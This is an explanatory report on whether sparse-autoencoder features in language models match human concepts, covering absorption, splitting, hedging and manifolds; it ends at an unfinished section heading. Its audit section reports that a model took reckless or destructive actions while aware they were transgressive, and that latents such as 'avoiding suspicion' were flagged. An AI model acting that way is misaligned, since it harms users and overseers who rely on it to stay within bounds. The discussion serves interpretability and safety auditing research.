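# Do the features found by mechanistic interpretability match human concepts?

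## Neurons, features, circuits and what counts as a match with a human concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers divide a network into small units, find out when each one is active and what happens when it is, and describe it in ordinary words, for example as having to do with tennis or insecure computer code. These descriptions presuppose that the units line up with concepts people already have. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards a network for good predictions without specifying which intermediate concepts the network uses to make them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a concept as any reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and allows for concepts that no human description fits.

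The idea that a network spreads a concept over many neurons goes back at least to Hinton's 1986 work. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and the deeper layers detect more complex patterns. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed explaining whole networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Language models were hard to explain this way until 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted thousands of fairly readable features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A year later the same group at Anthropic applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and looked for up to 34 million features at once.

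### Activations, neurons and directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. A reader sees at a glance that it is about tennis, names two players, and reports a championship match in England that ended in a decisive victory. If a language model also detects these properties, they must be encoded somewhere in its numbers.

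The model first splits the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the position of "Title" can receive information from "Wimbledon". The MLP works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP each add their output to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

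The hidden elements of the MLP are its neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on a given input. "Activation" can also mean the whole vector of numbers at a layer.

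Ideally, a neuron would be active on one concept, such as tennis, and on nothing else. Some neurons come close, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also cite the field's standard example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and car fronts, though its interpretation is disputed.

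Researchers therefore look at directions as well as neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates, and a single neuron is the case where only one coordinate has a nonzero weight. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, measures how far an activation points along a direction. The neuron axes are special in the hidden layer of an MLP because the ReLU acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such operation, and a property can lie along any direction in it.

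The famous evidence for meaningful directions came from word vectors in 2013, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". This evidence was less solid than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

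A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out a computation. Its nodes can be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the routes by which information passes between them. In a circuit for the headline, early units for "Djokovic" and "Wimbledon" might feed into a tennis unit in a middle layer, which then makes words such as "match" and "set" more likely to come next. The question of whether a network matches human concepts applies to its circuits as well as its units, because it could have a unit that corresponds to tennis and still use that unit in a way that looks nothing like how a sports reporter thinks.

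### Two hypotheses about storage

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent. The linear representation hypothesis gives this a mathematical form. In the version of Peng and colleagues, the activation vector f(x) for an input x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, or for short f(x) = Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in input x. For the headline, z for tennis would be large and z for cooking would be zero. The total number of features, M, may be very large, but only a few of the zᵢ are above zero for any one input. This second condition is called sparsity.

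The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some features this way. The days of the week are evidence against the strong form, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent them on a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak form has many confirmed instances. Lee and colleagues object that it is unclear what would refute the weak form, because success with one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

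They also describe a case in which researchers trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to its activations. Probes trained to tell black stones from white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but in different terms from those a spectator would have chosen.

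According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores M features in a space of d dimensions, with M much larger than d. At most d directions in that space can be exactly perpendicular, so at most d features could be stored without interference. Storing more requires directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and large spaces have many of these. With random directions and a fixed number of features active at once, the number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But the features then interfere with each other. A dot product with the tennis direction also includes a small contribution from every other active feature, and the total interference stays small only if few others are active. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features. M unknown numbers generally can't be determined from d known ones when M is larger than d, but there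 can be a unique solution when nearly all of the unknowns are zero.

If features overlap in this way, each neuron's axis overlaps with many feature directions, so we should expect polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and receives four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict the token after A with certainty but must divide its prediction among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always divides its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though the example involves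 no superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that has not yet been established.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose both hypotheses hold. There is then a tennis direction in the model, and nobody knows where it is. The usual tool for estimating it is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that analysts train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active elements. Those elements are its latents, and their number is the dictionary size. Write h for an activation vector of the model, and put hats on everything that is an estimate. An encoder turns h into latent activations, a decoder turns these back into an approximation of h, and a loss grades the result:

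Encoder: ẑ = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Decoder: ĥ = b + Σ ẑᵢâᵢ

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ ẑᵢ

Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions âᵢ. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total latent activation, scaled by a coefficient λ that the analyst sets. Analysts usually fix the directions âᵢ at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every ẑᵢ tiny and every âᵢ long, without making the latents any sparser. A popular variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

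Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, but an invented one with five latents and a three-dimensional activation is enough to show a single pass. Suppose the headline produces h = (2.0, 1.0, 0.2), b is zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and c subtracts 0.5 from each score.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with h | After subtracting 0.5 | Activation |
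|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| decisive victory | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| contract law | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| railways | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.04 | −1.54 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.5, 0.5, 0). This differs from h by (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), a squared error of 0.54. The latent activations sum to 2.0, so with λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.54 + 1.0 = 1.54.

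Without the subtraction, the cooking latent activates at 0.2 and the contract law latent at 0.4, the squared error falls to 0.16, and the activations sum to 3.6. At λ = 0.5 the loss is 1.96, which is worse than with the subtraction. At λ = 0.1 the description with more active latents has the lower loss, 0.52 against 0.74 for the sparse one. Whether a latent for contract law is active on a tennis headline can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of λ. The five-latent dictionary also has no latent for "England", so whatever the model represents about England must end up in the error or in some other latent.

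The loss has no term for tennis. People add the names in the left-hand column afterwards, by reading the texts on which a latent is most active and writing down what they have in common. For large dictionaries, a second language model reads the texts and writes the description. A latent is thus an estimate of a feature, and its description is a guess about what the latent represents. Both can be wrong, and both can change with dictionary size. A broad latent may split into narrower ones, or may fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent has absorbed.

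### Three things that "this latent is tennis" can mean

The weakest claim, a label match, is that the latent is active on the inputs that people would mark as being about tennis. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and distinguish degrees of fit. A unit detects a concept if it is active on every instance. It separates the concept if it is also silent on everything else in the data, and approximates it if both conditions also hold for inputs outside the data. Detection alone is weak evidence of a match, since a unit that is always active detects every concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a latent that comes close. It was active on over 96% of tokens, although its automated description was "references to discussions or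 mentions of climate change and its impacts".

A common score for label match is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of a concept's instances on which the unit is active) and precision (the share of the unit's active cases that are instances of the concept). Suppose 100 headlines are about tennis, and a unit is active on 90 of them and on 30 others. Recall is 0.9, precision is 0.75, and F1 is about 0.82. Even a high F1 can leave it unclear which concept a unit matches. If the basketballs in a set of pictures are the only orange things in it, a unit for orange and a unit for basketballs get the same score, and adding similar pictures won't separate them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) makes this point about a related method.

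Causal match is the stronger claim that removes this confusion. On the input side, the unit should respond when the concept changes and everything else stays the same, which one can test by swapping the basketball for an orange. On the output side, changing the unit should have the effect that the concept ought to have. Turning the tennis latent up should make the model write about tennis, and turning it down should make it stop. Researchers call such interventions steering. Freiesleben includes the output side in his definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Bricken and colleagues also ask that a feature's downstream effects be consistent with the interpretation of when it is active.

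Ronge and colleagues applied Freiesleben's two conditions to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model for which others had trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. A latent in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", met the conditions fairly well. It was active on coffee passages in English, German and Japanese, although it did not respond to words such as "portafilter" and "crema". When the researchers increased its activation, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

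A latent in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", which fits its activity on a page about coffee shops. It is also active on "coffin". Researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without intervention, the model wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the latent, it used other words, such as "casket". The latent apparently responds to the letters "coff". The label would match on a set of labelled texts with many cafés and no funerals, but it fails both parts of the causal test. The latent stays active when the coffee is removed and the letters remain, and suppressing it removes a word unrelated to coffee.

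Steering results are not always so easy to interpret. When the same researchers turned up the only tennis latent in layer 16 and had the model complete a sentence about its favourite sport, the answer changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only when they turned the latent up further. The latent might mix several concepts, its automated description might be wrong, or the steering might be at fault. Only a mixed latent would mean that the SAE had failed to isolate a concept. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that successfully steers a behaviour may not be the only place where the model represents it.

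Philosophers have asked for more than these two kinds of match. They also want the unit to play the part a concept plays in thought. Someone who has the concept of tennis knows that it is a sport, that it takes an opponent, and that whoever wins the final takes the title. Freiesleben deliberately does not require this. He uses "representation" in the sense in which the letter m represents mass in Newton's law, and leaves mental representation aside. Boge takes the stricter view. As Freiesleben reports it, networks develop "functional concept proxies", which serve a concept's inferential function in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, by contrast, sees evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but thinks our own ability to identify the concepts is severely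 limited.

Testing a latent on its own can't settle that disagreement. If something counts as the concept of tennis because of its ties to sport, opponents and winning, then the evidence has to come from circuits, specifically from whether activity in the tennis unit affects the units for those other things in the right way. Researchers can check label match and causal match one latent at a time, and most of the available evidence concerns these two kinds of match.

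### Reading features in an audit

These distinctions matter in practice because developers now examine latents when they assess whether a model is safe. The system card that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview includes a broad alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's internal analyses of that model, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To identify which latents mattered causally, analysts used gradient attributions, which estimate how much the output would change if a latent changed slightly.

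That check is useful, but it doesn't establish that the label is accurate. The "coff" latent also had a causal effect, since the coffin disappeared without it. An attribution can show that a latent contributes to an output even if the latent's description misstates what it contributes. If a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" is active while a model edits a log file, it might be tracking concealment by the model itself, stories about people who conceal things, or the vocabulary of security reports. An auditor who has only a label match cannot tell which. If no matching latent is active, that is no easier to interpret, because the dictionary may have no latent for the behaviour, or a narrower latent may be active instead.

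How close a match an auditor needs depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. A label match with few misses is enough to flag transcripts for human review, provided it holds up on unfamiliar text. Explaining why the model edited the log requires a causal match. Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, makes a stronger claim. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Such awareness involves connecting the act to a rule and to oneself as the one breaking it, which is close to what Boge thinks networks lack. Latents with a good label match would support a weaker claim, that the model's activations during the act resemble its activations on texts about wrongdoing.

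## Why training for sparse features can miss human concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, so a latent will match a human concept only if having a latent for that concept helps do this. It often does. A concept like tennis is rare and turns up alongside many others, so a dictionary with one latent for each such concept can rebuild many activations from a few latents. In a small simulation in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built activations from four artificial features that occurred independently of each other, and the SAE recovered all four perfectly. But human concepts are seldom independent. Every labrador is a dog and every comma is a punctuation mark, and for nested concepts like these, the dictionary with the lowest loss differs from the one a person would write.

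### How a general latent falls silent

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors p and c. Since "short" starts with S, the activation on that word is p + c. On other S-words it is p, ignoring whatever else the model represents about them. A person would want one latent for p and one for c. Both would then be active at 1 on "short", and the sparsity penalty would apply to a summed activation of 2.

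The second latent could instead point along (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives it the conventional length of one. At an activation of √2, this latent alone returns p + c.

| On the word "short" | Two separate latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Summed activation | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

This saving requires the "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice. Encoder weights of p − c achieve this by giving a score of 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The general latent is therefore active on "sofa" and "seven" but not on "short", which researchers call feature absorption.

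Training changes weights in small steps, so it matters that the sparsity penalty falls continuously on the way to absorption. If the second latent takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, it points along c + δp, and the first latent's activation drops to 1 − δ. The summed activation is then √(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ, which falls from 2 at the start to 1.62 halfway and 1.41 at the end. Chanin and colleagues prove the corresponding result without the length-one convention, where the sum falls from 2 to 1. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty, but the merged latent frees one of its k places for something else, and a simulation with a variant of that design also produced absorption.

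The effect also occurs when the nesting is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent was still active on inputs containing both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The general feature was present in the activations in these simulations, so a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the network.

### First letters in a real model

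The same researchers looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer. They chose first letters as the test concept because the correct answer is always clear and the model can use the information. After a few examples, the model completes "dog has the first letter:" with D. The researchers recorded the residual stream at each word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words, using the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

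Each letter had one or two latents that stood out, but no SAE matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Latent 6510 in layer 3 reached an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S", and most people would conclude from its most active examples that it detects this. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active instead.

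To test whether latent 1085 also carries the missing letter, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the wrong ones. Removing latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while the other latents had effects well below 0.5. Once the researchers had taken out only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the S probe, removing the latent had no significant effect. Its direction overlaps with the probe only about a fifth as much as that of the main S latent, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

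The labels for both latents would mislead an analyst. Latent 6510 is active in fewer places than the label "starts with S" implies, and the label "short" correctly describes where latent 1085 is active but leaves out part of what it does. The causal match is also inconsistent. When the researchers tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on another, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

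The absorption rate counts the words on which the probe is right, all the letter's own latents are inactive, and one other latent clearly carries the letter, as a share of all the words on which the probe is right. It is a conservative measure, since it leaves out cases where the general latent is merely weakened or several latents share the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same kind of test to Gemma-2-2B and measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 40 active latents per token on average. (BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number can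 vary from token to token.)

A rate near one half is alarming, but first letters may be an unusually hard case. Every word in the vocabulary has a first letter, so any latent for a single word can absorb the first-letter feature. The rate for a concept like deception could be much lower, but it is harder to measure because there is no undisputed list of instances.

### Splitting

In feature splitting, narrower latents replace a general one, whereas in absorption the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens it should. One of the Gemma SAEs has a latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues detected this split by training a probe on the best single latent and then on the best two. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further one added less than 0.01. For N, even the second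 made almost no difference.

A split like this does little harm, because both halves are easy to name and together make up the original concept. Splitting does more harm when the network uses the broader concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with latents for question marks, periods and commas but none for punctuation marks in general. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each narrower latent.

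*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives splitting and absorption from a single condition. In a dictionary that minimises the loss, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. Latents that matched the human concepts "Labrador" and "dog" would break this condition, because every Labrador is a dog. Splitting and absorption both satisfy it by making the nested categories mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with a set of breeds, while absorption keeps a "dog" latent that is active only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

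The derivation assumes an ideal encoder, but a real SAE passed the test. Dorrell checked every pair among 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of web text used to train it, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was widely active, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So if an SAE has no nested latents on its own training data, we learn little about whether the network has nested concepts, because the loss would have removed nested latents even if it did.

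In theory, latents can keep splitting until each example has its own. Suppose two latents with different directions rebuild an activation as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂. Their sparsity penalty is z₁ + z₂. A single latent pointing straight at the result would have a penalty equal to the length of that vector, which is always smaller by the triangle inequality. For example, if the two latents are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. With unlimited latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would therefore give each distinct direction in the data its own latent and contain no general concepts. Real dictionaries are far too small for that, but their level of detail still depends on their size, and larger ones often contain narrower versions of latents found in smaller ones.

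A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect and leave only the general concept. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, in which each kind is a shared direction plus a residual of size α specific to that kind. If k kinds are present at once, using only the shared direction gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). At this threshold, the error from dropping k residuals, kα², equals the reduction in the penalty from having k − 1 fewer active latents. With three kinds of fruit and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Confusingly, *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the general latent takes over the specific ones. The same network could thus appear to have a concept of fruit or separate concepts of apples, bananas and pears, depending on λ.

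### Merged concepts

Merging concepts can reduce the sparsity penalty even when, unlike in the "short" example, neither concept implies the other. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions, a single "red triangle" latent also lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. But the dictionary then needs a latent for each combination. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents if kept separate and 100 as combinations, so training favours this merging, which researchers call feature composition, more as dictionaries grow. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first one. It broke an "Einstein" latent into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

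Small dictionaries merge concepts for a different reason. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study an SAE with a single latent and two features, a general feature p and a specific feature c that occurs only with p. In one set-up, the activation is p on 30% of inputs, p + c on 10%, and zero otherwise. A latent along p misses c on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards c adds a small error when p occurs alone but reduces the error when both occur, and the average falls to about 0.07. The latent with the lowest error therefore represents neither concept cleanly. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other.

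To see how common this kind of merging, known as hedging, is in practice, the researchers took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. The old latents' directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance, as expected if the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones took up. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than in bigger ones, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

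### The wrong number of active latents

Besides the dictionary size, analysts choose L0, the average number of latents active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too low damages the whole dictionary. Most papers instead treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

The first simulation had five features, two of them active on average. With L0, the average number of active latents, set to 2, the SAE recovered all five. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but the SAE moved away from it. Four of the features tended to occur with the fifth, and each of their latents picked up a component of it. A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the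 true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. An analyst who compared the two by reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual standard, would therefore choose the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many correct ones survived. When L0 was too low, every latent was affected. The researchers suggest choosing the L0 at which latent directions overlap least, because mixed latents share components. This method found the true L0 in simulation, and in Gemma-2-2B it agreed with the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from simulations because nobody knows how many features a language model has active on a given token.

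### Matryoshka SAEs

If the loss causes these failures, then changing the loss might cure them. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary as a set of nested ones, like Russian dolls. Leaving out a small technical term, the loss is

Loss: Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. In their main experiment m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and BatchTopK supplies the sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. The first 2,048 have to rebuild the activation on "short" without the specific latent, so if the general latent went silent there, the inner reconstruction would lack p and its error would rise. The later latent then only has to add c.

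For example, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and also a general latent for female names that had no such gaps.

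On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It also did better in tests that remove one concept and check that others remain. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained, against 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and splitting come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits. This is compatible with Dorrell's result, which concerns the ordinary loss.

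Nesting only partly fixes the problem, however. The inner dictionaries are small, and hedging is worst in small dictionaries. The hedging study by Chanin and colleagues therefore describes Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. It proposes weighting the levels differently to balance the two, but neither goes away. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. The latents are also ordered by how useful they are for reconstruction, so common, broad concepts tend to come first. A concept that matters greatly to people but is rare in the training text may end up in the outer levels, where nesting protects it less.

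Other researchers keep a single dictionary but change how it is trained. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the training text that favor absorption, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *C2R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples. On Gemma-2-2B, the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, which eases the worry that this term would correct rare features too little.

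### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Networks store some concepts as smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, on which neighbouring points have similar meanings. This report has so far assumed that each concept is a single direction, which the SAE either finds or misses. The circle for the days of the week is one example of a manifold, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes others in Llama 3.1 8B, for ages, temperatures, years and colours. These manifolds also affect the output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually as well.

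An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. In global capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole manifold. For days of the week, the same latents reconstruct every day, and the mixture of their activations determines which one. In local tiling, each latent covers one part of the manifold, such as a single day or a few neighbouring days, and different latents activate as the concept's value changes.

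In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a detailed case of tiling in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts the next line break in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers found that it represents the character count along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Sparse features tiled the curve, each active over a limited range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain are active at particular locations. Attention heads twist the curve to estimate how many characters remain on the line. The model represents that estimate and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Interventions on these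 representations supported the account, and some character sequences disrupted the count.

In this case, the network represents "characters so far on this line", a concept anyone can understand, but no single feature corresponds to it. Each relevant feature corresponds to something like "roughly 40 characters in", which has a clear meaning but is not a concept people ordinarily use. Someone who examined the dictionary's features one at a time would find a set of very specific position detectors and could easily miss that together they track the character count.

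Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs handle manifolds in general by training five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Under global capture, a handful should have been enough, but the explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the shape occupies. The SAEs were mixing the two strategies, with many overlapping and partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

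These results suggest why steering with a single latent often works poorly. If the latent covers one patch of a curved surface, turning it up pushes the activation off the surface instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of latents instead, using a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. This method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and also found a group that tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by direction worked less well, because latents that belong to the same manifold do not necessarily point in similar directions. The researchers regard their method as a workaround, since flaws in the individual latents carry over to the group.

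### The geometry each design assumes

Curved concepts are a special case of a more general problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design implies an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant with an adjustable threshold. Suppose a network placed "cool", "warm" and "hot" at increasing distances along one direction. Any latent active on "warm" would then also be active on "cool" or "hot", whatever its weights and threshold. In a Top-k SAE, only the k latents with the highest values are active, which makes the boundaries more flexible, but every input gets the same number of latents however complex it is.

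The researchers built test data that break these assumptions. The first set was clusters of points in a plane, some of which couldn't be separated from the rest by a straight line. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. The second set had five clusters occupying between 6 and 126 dimensions. The Top-k SAE explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

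They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned example point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On activations from a vision model, some of its latents perfectly matched image classes, such as French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can produce latents that are too specialised.

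| Design | When a latent is active | Concepts it suits | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A weighted sum exceeds a threshold | Those that a flat boundary can separate | Those that differ in magnitude or need a curved boundary |
| Top-k | Its score is among the k highest | Those that differ in angle and have similar numbers of dimensions | Those with more dimensions than k |
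| SpaDE | The activation is near a learned point | Those that form separate clusters | Those that distance does not separate |

Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE design to suit the data. But the analyst would then have to know how the network arranges its concepts, which is much of what the SAE was supposed to reveal. Trying several designs helps, since one may find a concept that another misses. If none of them finds a concept, however, the reason could still be that they all miss concepts of that kind.

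The common designs do all assume that concepts are nearly perpendicular. They compute all their latent activations in one step, which works reliably only if the directions overlap little. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace the single step with a sequence, in which the SAE picks the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the best fit for what is left. On images of handwritten digits, the latents it picked first tended to look like whole digits and later ones like individual pen strokes. Ordinary SAEs tend to lose this kind of coarse-to-fine order, but digits are a much simpler test than language.

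The encoder also affects how related two concepts appear. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show that if the encoder has to use the same length-one directions as the decoder, with no added constants, training pushes latents that are active together to become perpendicular. Encoders with more freedom let such latents overlap. The same activations can therefore yield different angles under different encoders, so the angle between a "dog" latent and a "wolf" latent is uncertain evidence of how closely the network connects dogs with wolves.

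## Whether a network has one correct set of features

SAE training starts from random weights, so training the same design twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries. If only one has a latent for tennis, it is unclear whether tennis is a unit of the network or just a convenient way to describe its activations. The same doubt arises when dictionaries differ in size or training text, and when several circuits explain one behaviour equally well.

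### Runs that differ only in the random seed

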